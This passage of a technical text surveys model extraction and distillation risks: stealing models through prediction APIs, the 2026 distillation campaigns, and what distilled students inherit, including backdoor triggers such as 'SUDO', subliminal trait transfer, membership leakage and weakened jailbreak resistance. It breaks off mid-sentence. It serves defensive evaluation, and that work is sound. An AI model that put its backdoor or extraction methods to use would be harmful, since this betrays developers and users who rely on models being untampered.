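Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, were the first to extract models from commercial prediction services. They solved equations like the one above to copy a digit classifier from Amazon. The classifier was a logistic regression with 650 parameters (64 pixel weights and a constant for each of ten digits), and the attack took 650 queries and about a minute. Copying a second Amazon model took 1,485 queries. The copies matched the originals almost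 perfectly.

Neural networks need a different method. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack on a common type of network whose output, plotted against its input, is made up of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease is where one neuron switches on or off, so an attacker who finds the creases can work out the neurons' weights. The attack recovered a 100,000-parameter MNIST network with about three million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than $2^{-25}$.

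That attack needed precise numerical outputs. In 2024, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed this requirement in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. Using only labels, they recovered nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers. Withholding probabilities makes such an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

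An attacker who will settle for similar behaviour needs far fewer queries, especially with a good supply of unlabelled images. Jagielski and colleagues used 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. A copy trained only on the answers agreed with the target on about 54% of test images. When the copy was also trained on unlabelled images, agreement rose to about 89% with the same number of queries. A query count therefore means little unless the tester also states what data the attacker had.

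Language models are too large for the crease-finding attack, but an attacker can exploit their last layer to learn $h$, the number of internal values it takes as input. The layer multiplies these values by a fixed matrix to produce one logit for each of the tens of thousands of words and word fragments in the vocabulary. Every list of logits is therefore a combination of the same $h$ patterns, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can find $h$ by counting how many are linearly independent.

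In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final matrix of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, up to a change of coordinates. For less than $20, they recovered both matrices and found that Ada's hidden layers were 1,024 numbers wide and Babbage's 2,048. They estimated that recovering the same matrix from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on interface options that revealed some of the model's log-probabilities, and it recovered only one layer, which can't be run as a model on its own.

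Most copying of language models uses their text output, and how well it appears to work depends heavily on how it is measured. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results competitive with ChatGPT, but the copies had mainly learned its style and had closed little of the gap on tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning.

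Reasoning traces changed this. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and the reasoning a Google Gemini model had produced for them. The open model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when made to reason for longer. The Gemini model solved 18. The team used far more than 1,000 queries, since it collected reasoning for about 59,000 questions and kept the most useful examples. The copied skill was also narrow, and the open model was already capable before training.

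OpenAI has since reported, in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), that students trained on exact traces did better on coding and defensive security tasks than students trained on high-level summaries. O'Shei (2026) summarises the result in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in withholding its traces, but the finding fits what attackers sought in the campaigns described below.

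### What a copy adds to later attacks

A copy lets an attacker prepare attacks in private, as in the surrogate attacks of 2016 and 2017, but those came with no assurance that anything would transfer. Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, proved that under certain conditions it must. Their attack on an image $x$ runs as follows:

1. Query the target with a few images and train a student on the probabilities it returns.
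2. Use PGD, the many-step gradient attack, to find an altered version of $x$, within a distance $\delta$, that fools the student.
3. Send the altered image to the target. If the target makes the same mistake, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the image and the target's probabilities to the training set, train a new student, and return to step 2.

The proof assumes that each student reproduces the target's probabilities to within $\varepsilon/4$ on every image in its training set, that the difference between student and target changes no faster than a fixed rate $\beta$ near $x$, and that PGD always fools the current student.

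All the failed images lie within $\delta$ of $x$, so a new one eventually lands within $\varepsilon/4\beta$ of an earlier one. The student matches the target at the earlier image, and the two models can't diverge much over so short a distance. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, they therefore give the new image the same wrong label, which means the attack has fooled the target.

The theorem guarantees only that the attack succeeds after a finite number of rounds. It doesn't limit that number, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which leaves room for a vast number of well-separated failures. The guarantee also depends heavily on the assumption about PGD. If no change within $\delta$ could fool the target, a faithful enough student would eventually resist such changes too, and PGD would fail. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every model can be fooled. It also doesn't cover services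 that return only labels, and Lukyanov and colleagues say that extending it to them would need significant changes.

Their experiments are more informative about how many queries an attack needs. Against a ResNet-50 classifier, an attack using a student with only three convolutional layers needed an average of 32.8 queries to find its first adversarial example on CIFAR-10 and 24 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Square, the random-patch attack that is part of AutoAttack, needed 193 on CIFAR-100, even though it could change each pixel by twice as much.

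These averages warrant caution because they include only successful attacks, count any wrong answer as a success, and come from attacks on poor classifiers, with accuracies of 82% and 47%. They also seem to leave out the queries used to train the first student. With a larger student, ResNet-18, the reported average on CIFAR-10 is 530 queries, but the attack began by labelling 600 images. The omission hardly matters for the small student, because that attack began with 10 images.

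The small student needed 34, 32.8 and 37.7 queries against targets of 34, 50 and 101 layers, so the target's size made little difference. Larger students needed more, up to 4,520. An attacker who wants one wrong answer is better off with a crude copy that is accurate near a single image than with a good copy of the whole model.

A distilled surrogate can also save computing time. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, distilled two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, into one ResNet-18 student and used it to attack a third network, GoogLeNet. In the better of their two methods, the student switched teachers every four rounds of training. Its adversarial examples fooled GoogLeNet 95% of the time, compared with 96% for examples made on both teachers together. Generating 10,000 examples took 33 seconds with the student and 200 seconds with the two teachers.

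The attacker never queried GoogLeNet during training, so this study concerns surrogates in general and doesn't measure extraction. All the networks learned from the same CIFAR-10 images, which helps attacks transfer. ResNet-50 alone reached 93% success, so distillation improved speed more than success. The altered pixels differed from the originals by about 25 of 255 brightness levels on average, which is a generous allowance. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 made the student a worse surrogate. Pradhan and colleagues suggest this happened because softer labels blur the decision boundaries.

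With language models, copying has a clearer effect on transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, studied jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) on 20 open models. Jailbreaks transferred better between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. To test whether the similarity was the cause, the researchers trained a source model on a target model's answers to harmless prompts. Jailbreaks prepared on this distilled model transferred to the target better than those prepared on the original source model.

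A developer who watches only for harmful requests would miss this kind of preparation, because the traffic used to build the copy contains none. The result may also matter to a company that publishes a small distilled model and keeps its large teacher on a server, because the published student is already a copy of the teacher that anyone can download. Before release, the company should test whether attacks prepared on the student also work on the teacher.

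### The campaigns of 2026

Unauthorised distillation became a political dispute in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service:

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought | Stated basis for naming it |
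|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, vision, and later reasoning traces | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

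Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says that the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. It also says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Other American developers reported similar activity. Google counted 100,000 queries to Gemini in one case, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to access American models in a disclosure to a congressional committee, according to Just Security. In April a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Michael Kratsios, the presidential technology adviser, said that foreign developers could use such campaigns to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios,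 *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

In September, a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. They also allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

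At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the record of a model's working that customers don't see. The operators used a flaw, which OpenAI has since fixed, to get the models to reproduce the reasoning as readable text. They didn't break the encryption or enter a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it shut the operation down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of it was connected.

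China's government denies the charges. Its embassy called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and after the July accusation China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other AI systems. Johnson writes in CyberScoop that the publication had asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

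Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several independent researchers pointed to a lack of proof for the July claim, and that some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and, when asked, declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic lists the kinds of evidence it relied on but not the data, so outsiders can't check its attributions either. In the same post, Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

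The agencies' advisory has a problem with dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out a month later. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, although the agencies may mean later updates of the two Chinese models. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers for download under a permissive licence.

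None of this makes it likely that the traffic was imaginary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described large-scale querying, and Anthropic says that other companies saw some of the same actors. But the published evidence can't show how much the resulting data contributed to any particular model. Many of the sixteen million exchanges may never have reached a training set. According to the advisory itself, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work. Showing that distillation was the core of Kimi K3's development would require comparing it with a version trained without the disputed data, which only Moonshot could build.

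### Estimating what a copy would cost

A developer is in a much better position, because they can copy their own model and measure the result. The cost of the cheapest copy they make is an upper limit on what an attacker would have to spend. An attacker who knows a better method could spend less.

1. **Choose the goal.** Decide whether the main worry is a rival product, a surrogate for attacks or the loss of the parameters, and measure accuracy, fidelity or the difference in outputs accordingly.
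2. **Limit the tester to an outsider's resources.** Use public data and public starting models, and query through the customer interface. For the cheque reader, MNIST would be a realistic source of images.
3. **Train copies at several budgets**, such as 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, and plot the results. Choose some queries near the copy's decision boundary as well as at random.
4. **Train a baseline with no queries at all.** If free data alone gives a model that is 97% accurate, a copy with 98% accuracy owes little to the target.
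5. **Retrain the original from a different random start** and measure how often the two versions agree. A copy that agrees with the target about as often is as faithful as a retrained original.
6. **Attack each copy and send the results to the target.** A copy too poor to sell may still be a good surrogate.

The fourth step suggests a useful summary figure, the share of the gap that the copy has closed:

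$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{copy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{target} - \text{baseline}}$$

In the *s1* experiment, distillation raised the number of problems the open model solved from 8 to 15 out of 30. Its teacher solved 18, so distillation closed 70% of the gap. On a test this small, one more or one fewer correct answer from the distilled model would change this figure by ten percentage points, so a developer should use a much larger test.

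The next step is to convert the number of queries into money and time. If an attacker makes $n$ queries at a cost of $c$ each, using $k$ accounts each limited to $r$ queries a day, the queries cost $nc$ and take $n/(kr)$ days. Collecting the data and training the copy add to both. If an answer with its reasoning is 2,000 tokens long and the developer charges $10 per million tokens, each answer costs 2 cents, so 59,000 answers would cost about $1,200 and 16 million about $320,000.

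Time depends almost entirely on the number of accounts. The table applies the cheque reader's limit of 100 queries a day to four of the query counts above:

| What the queries bought | Queries | One account | 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's digit classifier, 2016 | 650 | 7 days | Under a day |
| Reasoning traces for *s1*, 2025 | 59,000 | 1.6 years | Under a day |
| A 100,000-parameter network, 2020 | 3 million | 82 years | 2 days |
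| The exchanges Anthropic counted, 2026 | 16 million | 438 years | 7 days |

A developer who calculates the cost of copying the model through a single account will therefore greatly overestimate their protection. In the two days OpenAI singled out, its suspicious users sent an average of four prompts each. The estimate should include the number of accounts an attacker can obtain and the price of each, as well as the price of a query.

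## Checking what the student took over from its teacher

A developer who distils a model usually wants the teacher's skills without its faults, but training on the teacher's outputs can pass on both. The student may repeat the teacher's mistakes, respond to a trigger that somebody hid in the teacher, or reveal private records from the teacher's training data. A student language model may also lose safeguards that its base model (the model the developer started from) had. An accuracy test on ordinary inputs can miss all of these problems.

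### Shared errors

Many companies distil from a teacher that anyone can download. An attacker can then prepare adversarial examples on the teacher and try them on the student without building a surrogate through queries.

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) measured how well one such attack transfers from teacher to student. The attack uses a single pattern of pixel changes that makes a model classify almost any CIFAR-10 image as one chosen class. It succeeded on 94% of images with a ResNet-34 teacher and on 85% to 97% with smaller students of other architectures.

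These rates probably overstate the effect of distillation. The pattern came from an earlier attack whose designers had optimised it with a stand-in student, and it was large enough to be noticeable. Patterns of this kind also tend to transfer between unrelated networks, and the comparison included no undistilled networks with the students' architectures. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the equivalent pattern fooled the teacher and the students only about 1% of the time. We can't use that result to judge transfer, because the attack had already failed on the teacher.

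There is better evidence on ordinary mistakes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text. Their students learned from the usual weighted sum of two losses, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the teacher's probabilities $p$ and $1-\alpha$ on the correct label $y$, and the researchers varied $\alpha$. If $q$ stands for the student's probabilities, the gradient for its logit $z_k$ at temperature 1 is

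$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - (1-\alpha)\,y_k - \alpha\,p_k$$

so training pulls the student towards $q_k = (1-\alpha)y_k + \alpha p_k$. Suppose that the teacher gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.7 of being a 1 and 0.3 of being a 7. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the student's target is 0.65 for the 7, and the correct label wins. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the target is 0.37 for the 7 and 0.63 for the 1, so the student learns the mistake.

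To separate the teacher's influence from chance, the researchers also trained control models, some without a teacher and some with a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability. They then counted how often each model agreed with the real teacher. Where distillation had a clear effect, it mostly raised agreement on inputs that the teacher got wrong. A small language model trained on Shakespeare agreed with its teacher's errors up to 10 percentage points more often than the best control did, but with the teacher's correct answers only about 2 points more often.

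Part of this asymmetry is expected. Two models trained on the same labels already agree on most inputs that the teacher gets right, so there is little room for improvement on those inputs. The students also didn't become worse overall. On ImageNet, distillation raised a smaller student's accuracy from 68.0% to 70.3%, although in many other image and sound tests the uninformative "teacher" produced the most accurate students.

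How much a student copies its teacher's errors depends on how closely the teacher fits its training data. One set of ResNet-50 teachers got 99.98% of their training images right, so their probabilities added almost nothing to the labels, and students' agreement with their errors rose by about 0.2 points. A second set, trained on randomly altered images, got only 84% of their training images right but did better on new ones. Students' agreement with these teachers' errors rose by about 12 points, so a teacher that is more accurate on new images can pass on more of its mistakes.

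In the most direct test, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher to write "tha" in place of "the". On a fixed set of prompts, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times. Students wrote it an average of 436 times at $\alpha = 0.9$, 199 times at 0.5 and 106 times at 0.1. A control model that had no teacher also wrote it 106 times.

Raising the temperature reduced the copying, but it also removed the benefit of distillation. These are the largest gains in agreement for a language model half as wide as its teacher:

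| Temperature | Agreement with teacher's errors | Agreement with teacher's correct answers | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.32 points | +1.85 points | 57.5% |
| 2 | +3.80 points | +0.85 points | 57.2% |
| 4 | +2.20 points | +0.11 points | 57.0% |

Without distillation, the same model was 57.1% accurate.

A developer can check which errors the student took over from its teacher by comparing it with the undistilled model from the white-box procedure. Suppose that the cheque reader's teacher misreads 200 of 10,000 digits, and that the student repeats 120 of these errors and the comparison model repeats 70. Those 70 digits are probably hard for any model, so distillation accounts for about 50 of the student's errors. The developer should then create adversarial examples using the teacher and test the student and the comparison model on them. If the student misclassifies many more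 of them, a lower $\alpha$ or a teacher that attackers can't download may help.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule trained into a model. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. For example, an attacker could publish an accurate digit classifier that reads any digit with a small dot beside it as a 9. A company that downloaded it to use as a teacher would find nothing wrong in an ordinary accuracy test.

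Distillation mostly removes standard backdoors. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on clean data, and if no input contains the trigger, those outputs never include the bad behaviour. In *INK* (2023), four standard backdoors usually failed after distillation, but the paper's own backdoor, which uses natural features of images as triggers, survived.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, got a similar result with language models. They took six versions of Llama 2 with backdoors meant to make them answer harmful requests, and distilled each into a clean Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer:

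| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A mention of a chosen topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" at the end | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

These triggers are rare by design, so that nobody sets them off by accident, and they hardly ever appear in Alpaca. De Muri and colleagues therefore built a trigger from three words that are each common in the distillation data but seldom occur together. Each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probabilities for the unwanted answer. A student trained on the full probabilities picks up these small shifts, even though the teacher's written answers look normal. They tried this with harmful requests and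 with a harmless behaviour, replying in French:

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without | French, with trigger | French, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French results show that a trigger can survive distillation, but the harmful-request results are less clear. The trigger made no difference to the Mistral student, which had become less safe in general, and the Qwen student was unsafe almost half the time without the trigger. An ordinary safety test would have caught the unsafe behaviour in both students.

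The attacker also has to guess which data the developer will use. In a test with Llama 3 models, a trigger chosen for Alpaca worked 23.9% of the time after distillation on Alpaca, but only 7.8% and 8.9% of the time after distillation on two other datasets. For comparison, students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time with no trigger. When the attacker prepared for all three datasets, the rates were 16.9%, 59.9% and 36.9%. Distilling on unpublished data should therefore make this attack harder, but probably not impossible, because the trigger words are common.

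For image classifiers, Wang and Zhao found a simpler method. They trained a normal teacher, then continued training it on images with a barely visible trigger at about a hundredth of the original learning rate. They suggest that the low learning rate ties the backdoor to the normal task, so that it slightly affects the teacher's outputs on clean images too. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 61% to 99.9% of images in the distilled students, depending on the student and the distillation method. It worked on only 3% to 5% when neither teacher nor student had a backdoor.

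Checking the teacher may not help, because a backdoor can be dormant in the teacher and become active in the student. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a backdoor. The attacker repeatedly distils a stand-in student from the teacher, then adjusts the teacher so that it classifies images with the trigger correctly while the stand-in misclassifies them. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 1.5% of images with a ResNet-50 teacher and on 77% to 99.9% with its students, even though the distillation data were clean. On a subset of ImageNet, it worked on 53% to 92% with the students.

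Chen and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, a standard detection tool, on three of their teachers. For each class, the tool searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify every image as that class, and it flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. It found nothing in two teachers and flagged two wrong classes in the third.

Wang and Zhao doubt that this is a real backdoor. They suspect that the trigger is an adversarial pattern that fools most models, and that the attacker has trained the teacher to resist it but the student doesn't inherit this resistance. Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They optimised the trigger in advance to fool a clean teacher and its student, and a plain white square used in its place worked on only 1% to 2% of images with the students. Their reported success rate of 0% on clean models counts against it, but that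 figure is hard to reconcile with a trigger optimised to fool such models, unless they tested the clean models without the trigger.

The student is unsafe either way, but the remedy depends on whether the trigger also works on the undistilled comparison model, so a developer who finds a trigger should test it there. If it works on both models, changing the teacher won't help, and the model needs training that makes it more robust. If it works only on the student, the developer should discard the teacher or the data. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) showed that poisoned data can plant a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. The attacker adds images that contain the trigger and are altered so that the teacher assigns them to the attacker's chosen class. The attack worked even when only 10% of the data were poisoned.

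Developers should therefore scan the student itself, regardless of what a scan of the teacher showed, and keep a record of where the teacher and the data came from. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the student has no backdoor, because each tool tests for particular kinds of trigger.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Language models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher that prefers owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

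Removing suspicious text from the data won't stop this, since the numbers contain no references to owls. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier researchers traced much of the effect to a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Most of the effect disappeared when they left these positions out of training.

Building the student on a different base model from the teacher's may reduce the risk of this effect, but it doesn't rule it out. At first the effect seemed to require a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between models that started from different random weights, saw their data in a different order or learned from different collections of text. It also reports that traits passed in both directions between two models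 of different sizes. A statistically significant effect can still be small, so a different base model may still offer some protection.

The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, though some of the most reliable original results came from that service.

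The early experiments used simple traits such as favourite animals, which Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper notes as a limitation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the experiments to a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in a simulated task, but found that success depended heavily on the exact set-up. These results are good evidence that complex behaviour can spread this way, but a poor guide to how often it does in ordinary distillation.

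Existing defences usually require the developer to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes one that adds the instruction behind the trait to the training examples, which the developer cannot do without knowing the instruction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that might avoid this problem. It identifies acquired traits from the changes that LoRA made to the student, without using the distillation data.

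A simpler test is to ask the student and its base model the same questions about preferences, values and conduct, and compare their answers. The questions should go beyond traits the teacher is known to have. In tests with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often picked up a preference for a colour related to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than for the favourite itself. The developer should also repeat the test with the system prompt used in training (the standing instructions given to the model), because an acquired trait may not appear under a different one.

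### Private data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who finds that a patient's record was in the training set learns that the patient has the disease.

Distillation looks like a natural protection, because the developer can train the teacher on private records and the student on the teacher's answers to public inputs. In 2023, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested this with an attack that has four steps:

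1. Train many teachers on similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Distil each teacher into a student.
3. Give the record to every student, note the logit for the correct class, and fit a normal distribution to the results for each half.
4. Give the record to the real student and compare how likely its logit $s$ is under the two distributions.

The final comparison is a ratio:

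$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

Suppose the logits average 8 with the record and 5 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the real student's logit is 7, then $\Lambda = e^{-0.5}/e^{-2} \approx 4.5$, so this logit is about 4.5 times as likely if the record was in the teacher's training set as if it was not.

On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, so distillation did give some protection. But it gave almost none for 5% of the records, where the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on a set of shopping records and less than 4 on a set of hospital records.

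The teacher's answers about other inputs carry the information. In one example, the private record was a photograph of a red parrot. The researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on this photograph by looking only at the teacher's answers for ten other images. Only two of these showed birds. Most of the rest showed other things of a similar red, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to call them birds.

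Leakage was worse when the teacher's and student's data were similar and the temperature was higher. Defensive distillation uses a high temperature and the same data for both models, so it is a poor choice for protecting records. The temperature finding also conflicts with the earlier results on shared errors, where a higher temperature reduced the copying of mistakes.

Jagielski and colleagues suggest removing records that appear in both the teacher's and the student's data. They also suggest limiting what the teacher can leak, for example with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to put a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. No attack on the student can reveal more about the teacher's records than an attack on the teacher could, so limiting what the teacher can leak also limits what the student can leak about those records.

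The language model in the study had only four layers, so its results don't give a leakage rate for a modern one. Training a hundred copies of a large model for the attack would cost too much. A developer can instead invent a few hundred records, put half of them in the teacher's training data, and check whether the student assigns that half higher probabilities than the other half. For smaller models, the full attack is affordable, and the developer should report leakage for the most exposed records as well as the average.

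### Safeguards

Developers train most commercial language models to refuse harmful requests. A student could plausibly learn this from a teacher that refuses reliably. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, fine-tuned three open models on those replies with LoRA, and tested the models on 3,150 other prompts. Attacks on o1-mini succeeded 3.1% of the time.

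| Model | Successful attacks before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students did worse after training on the full set. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the increases were statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave almost the same result, 19.8%.

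The last column suggests that the main cause was o1-mini's "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without revealing anything harmful. About a third of its replies were of this kind. A student that copies them may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning where the teacher stops. When Zhang and colleagues removed these replies, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before distillation. Gemma improved but stayed less safe than its base model, so something else also contributed.

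Narrow training can also make a model forget what it knew. All three students lost about 5 to 8 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and removing the boundary answers barely helped. The researchers also suggest that distillation magnified o1-mini's weaknesses, but offer little direct evidence.

Distilling reasoning gives more mixed results. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models, including several that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. One class of attack adds misleading guidance to the end of a harmful request. Distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted these attacks better than the original models did, and two other Qwen models hardly changed after distillation. For Llama-3.1-70B, the attacks' success rate on one standard set of harmful requests was 7.9% before distillation and 58.6% after.

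Li and colleagues' conclusion that simple distillation of reasoning systematically weakens safety is too strong for this class of attack. It fits better with a second class, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The distilled models were generally more vulnerable to these attacks, possibly because they had become better at continuing a line of reasoning.

The students' starting points probably explain some of the differences. Llama-3.1-70B had already had safety training, which further training could damage, while Qwen2.5-32B was a base model with much less safety training to damage. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B improved even though Li and colleagues list it among the instruction-tuned models too. The mix of training data also matters, because a student gets little training in when to refuse if almost all the examples reward solving the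 problem.

A developer therefore can't predict the result from the teacher's safety record. The test should cover several languages and classes of attack, because an average can hide a failure as large as Llama's. It should also include harmless requests, since a student that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones.

### A checklist for the student, its teacher and its base model

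1. **Put all three models through the same tests**, with the same prompts, settings and judge. For a classifier trained from scratch, the undistilled comparison model takes the place of the base model.
2. **Train the student several times** from different random seeds. A difference that appears in only one run, like Llama's 1.4 points, may be chance.
3. **Run every test that applies** and look for the signs in this table:

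| Test | What to measure on each model | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | Share of the teacher's errors it repeats | The student repeats many more than the base model |
| Adversarial examples made on the teacher | Success rate | They fool the student more often than the base model |
| Backdoor scan | Any triggers found, tried on all three | A trigger works on the student but not on the base model |
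| Preferences and conduct | Answers to the same questions | The student has moved towards the teacher, or towards a related trait |
| Membership inference | Accuracy on the teacher's most exposed records | The attack beats guessing on the student |
| Harmful requests | Success rate by language and class of attack | The student does worse than the base model on any of them |
| Harmless requests | Refusals and task accuracy | The student refuses more or solves less |

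4. **Use the pattern to choose a remedy.** If the student has moved away from its base model and towards the teacher, change the teacher or give it less weight. If the student is worse than both, as Gemma was, look first at the training data.
5. **Repeat the tests on the exact file that will ship**, because quantisation or further fine-tuning can change the results.

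## Training a student that resists attack better

If neither the teacher nor the student was trained on altered images, an attacker can usually fool the student, even when the teacher had no faults. Two of the inventors of defensive distillation tried to fix their method in 2017, but they still didn't train on altered images. Methods that do train on them have worked much better.

### The 2017 revision of defensive distillation

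Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could get round the original method, either through an undefended surrogate or with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their new version has four steps:

1. Train a first network in the usual way, on the correct labels and at a softmax temperature of 1.
2. Run every training image through it 20 times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and measure how much the logits vary.
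3. Add an "outlier" class, and split each image's label between its correct class and the outlier class according to that variation.
4. Train a second network with the same architecture on the new labels, again at a temperature of 1.

If $\sigma(x)$ is the variation for image $x$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest for any image, the label is

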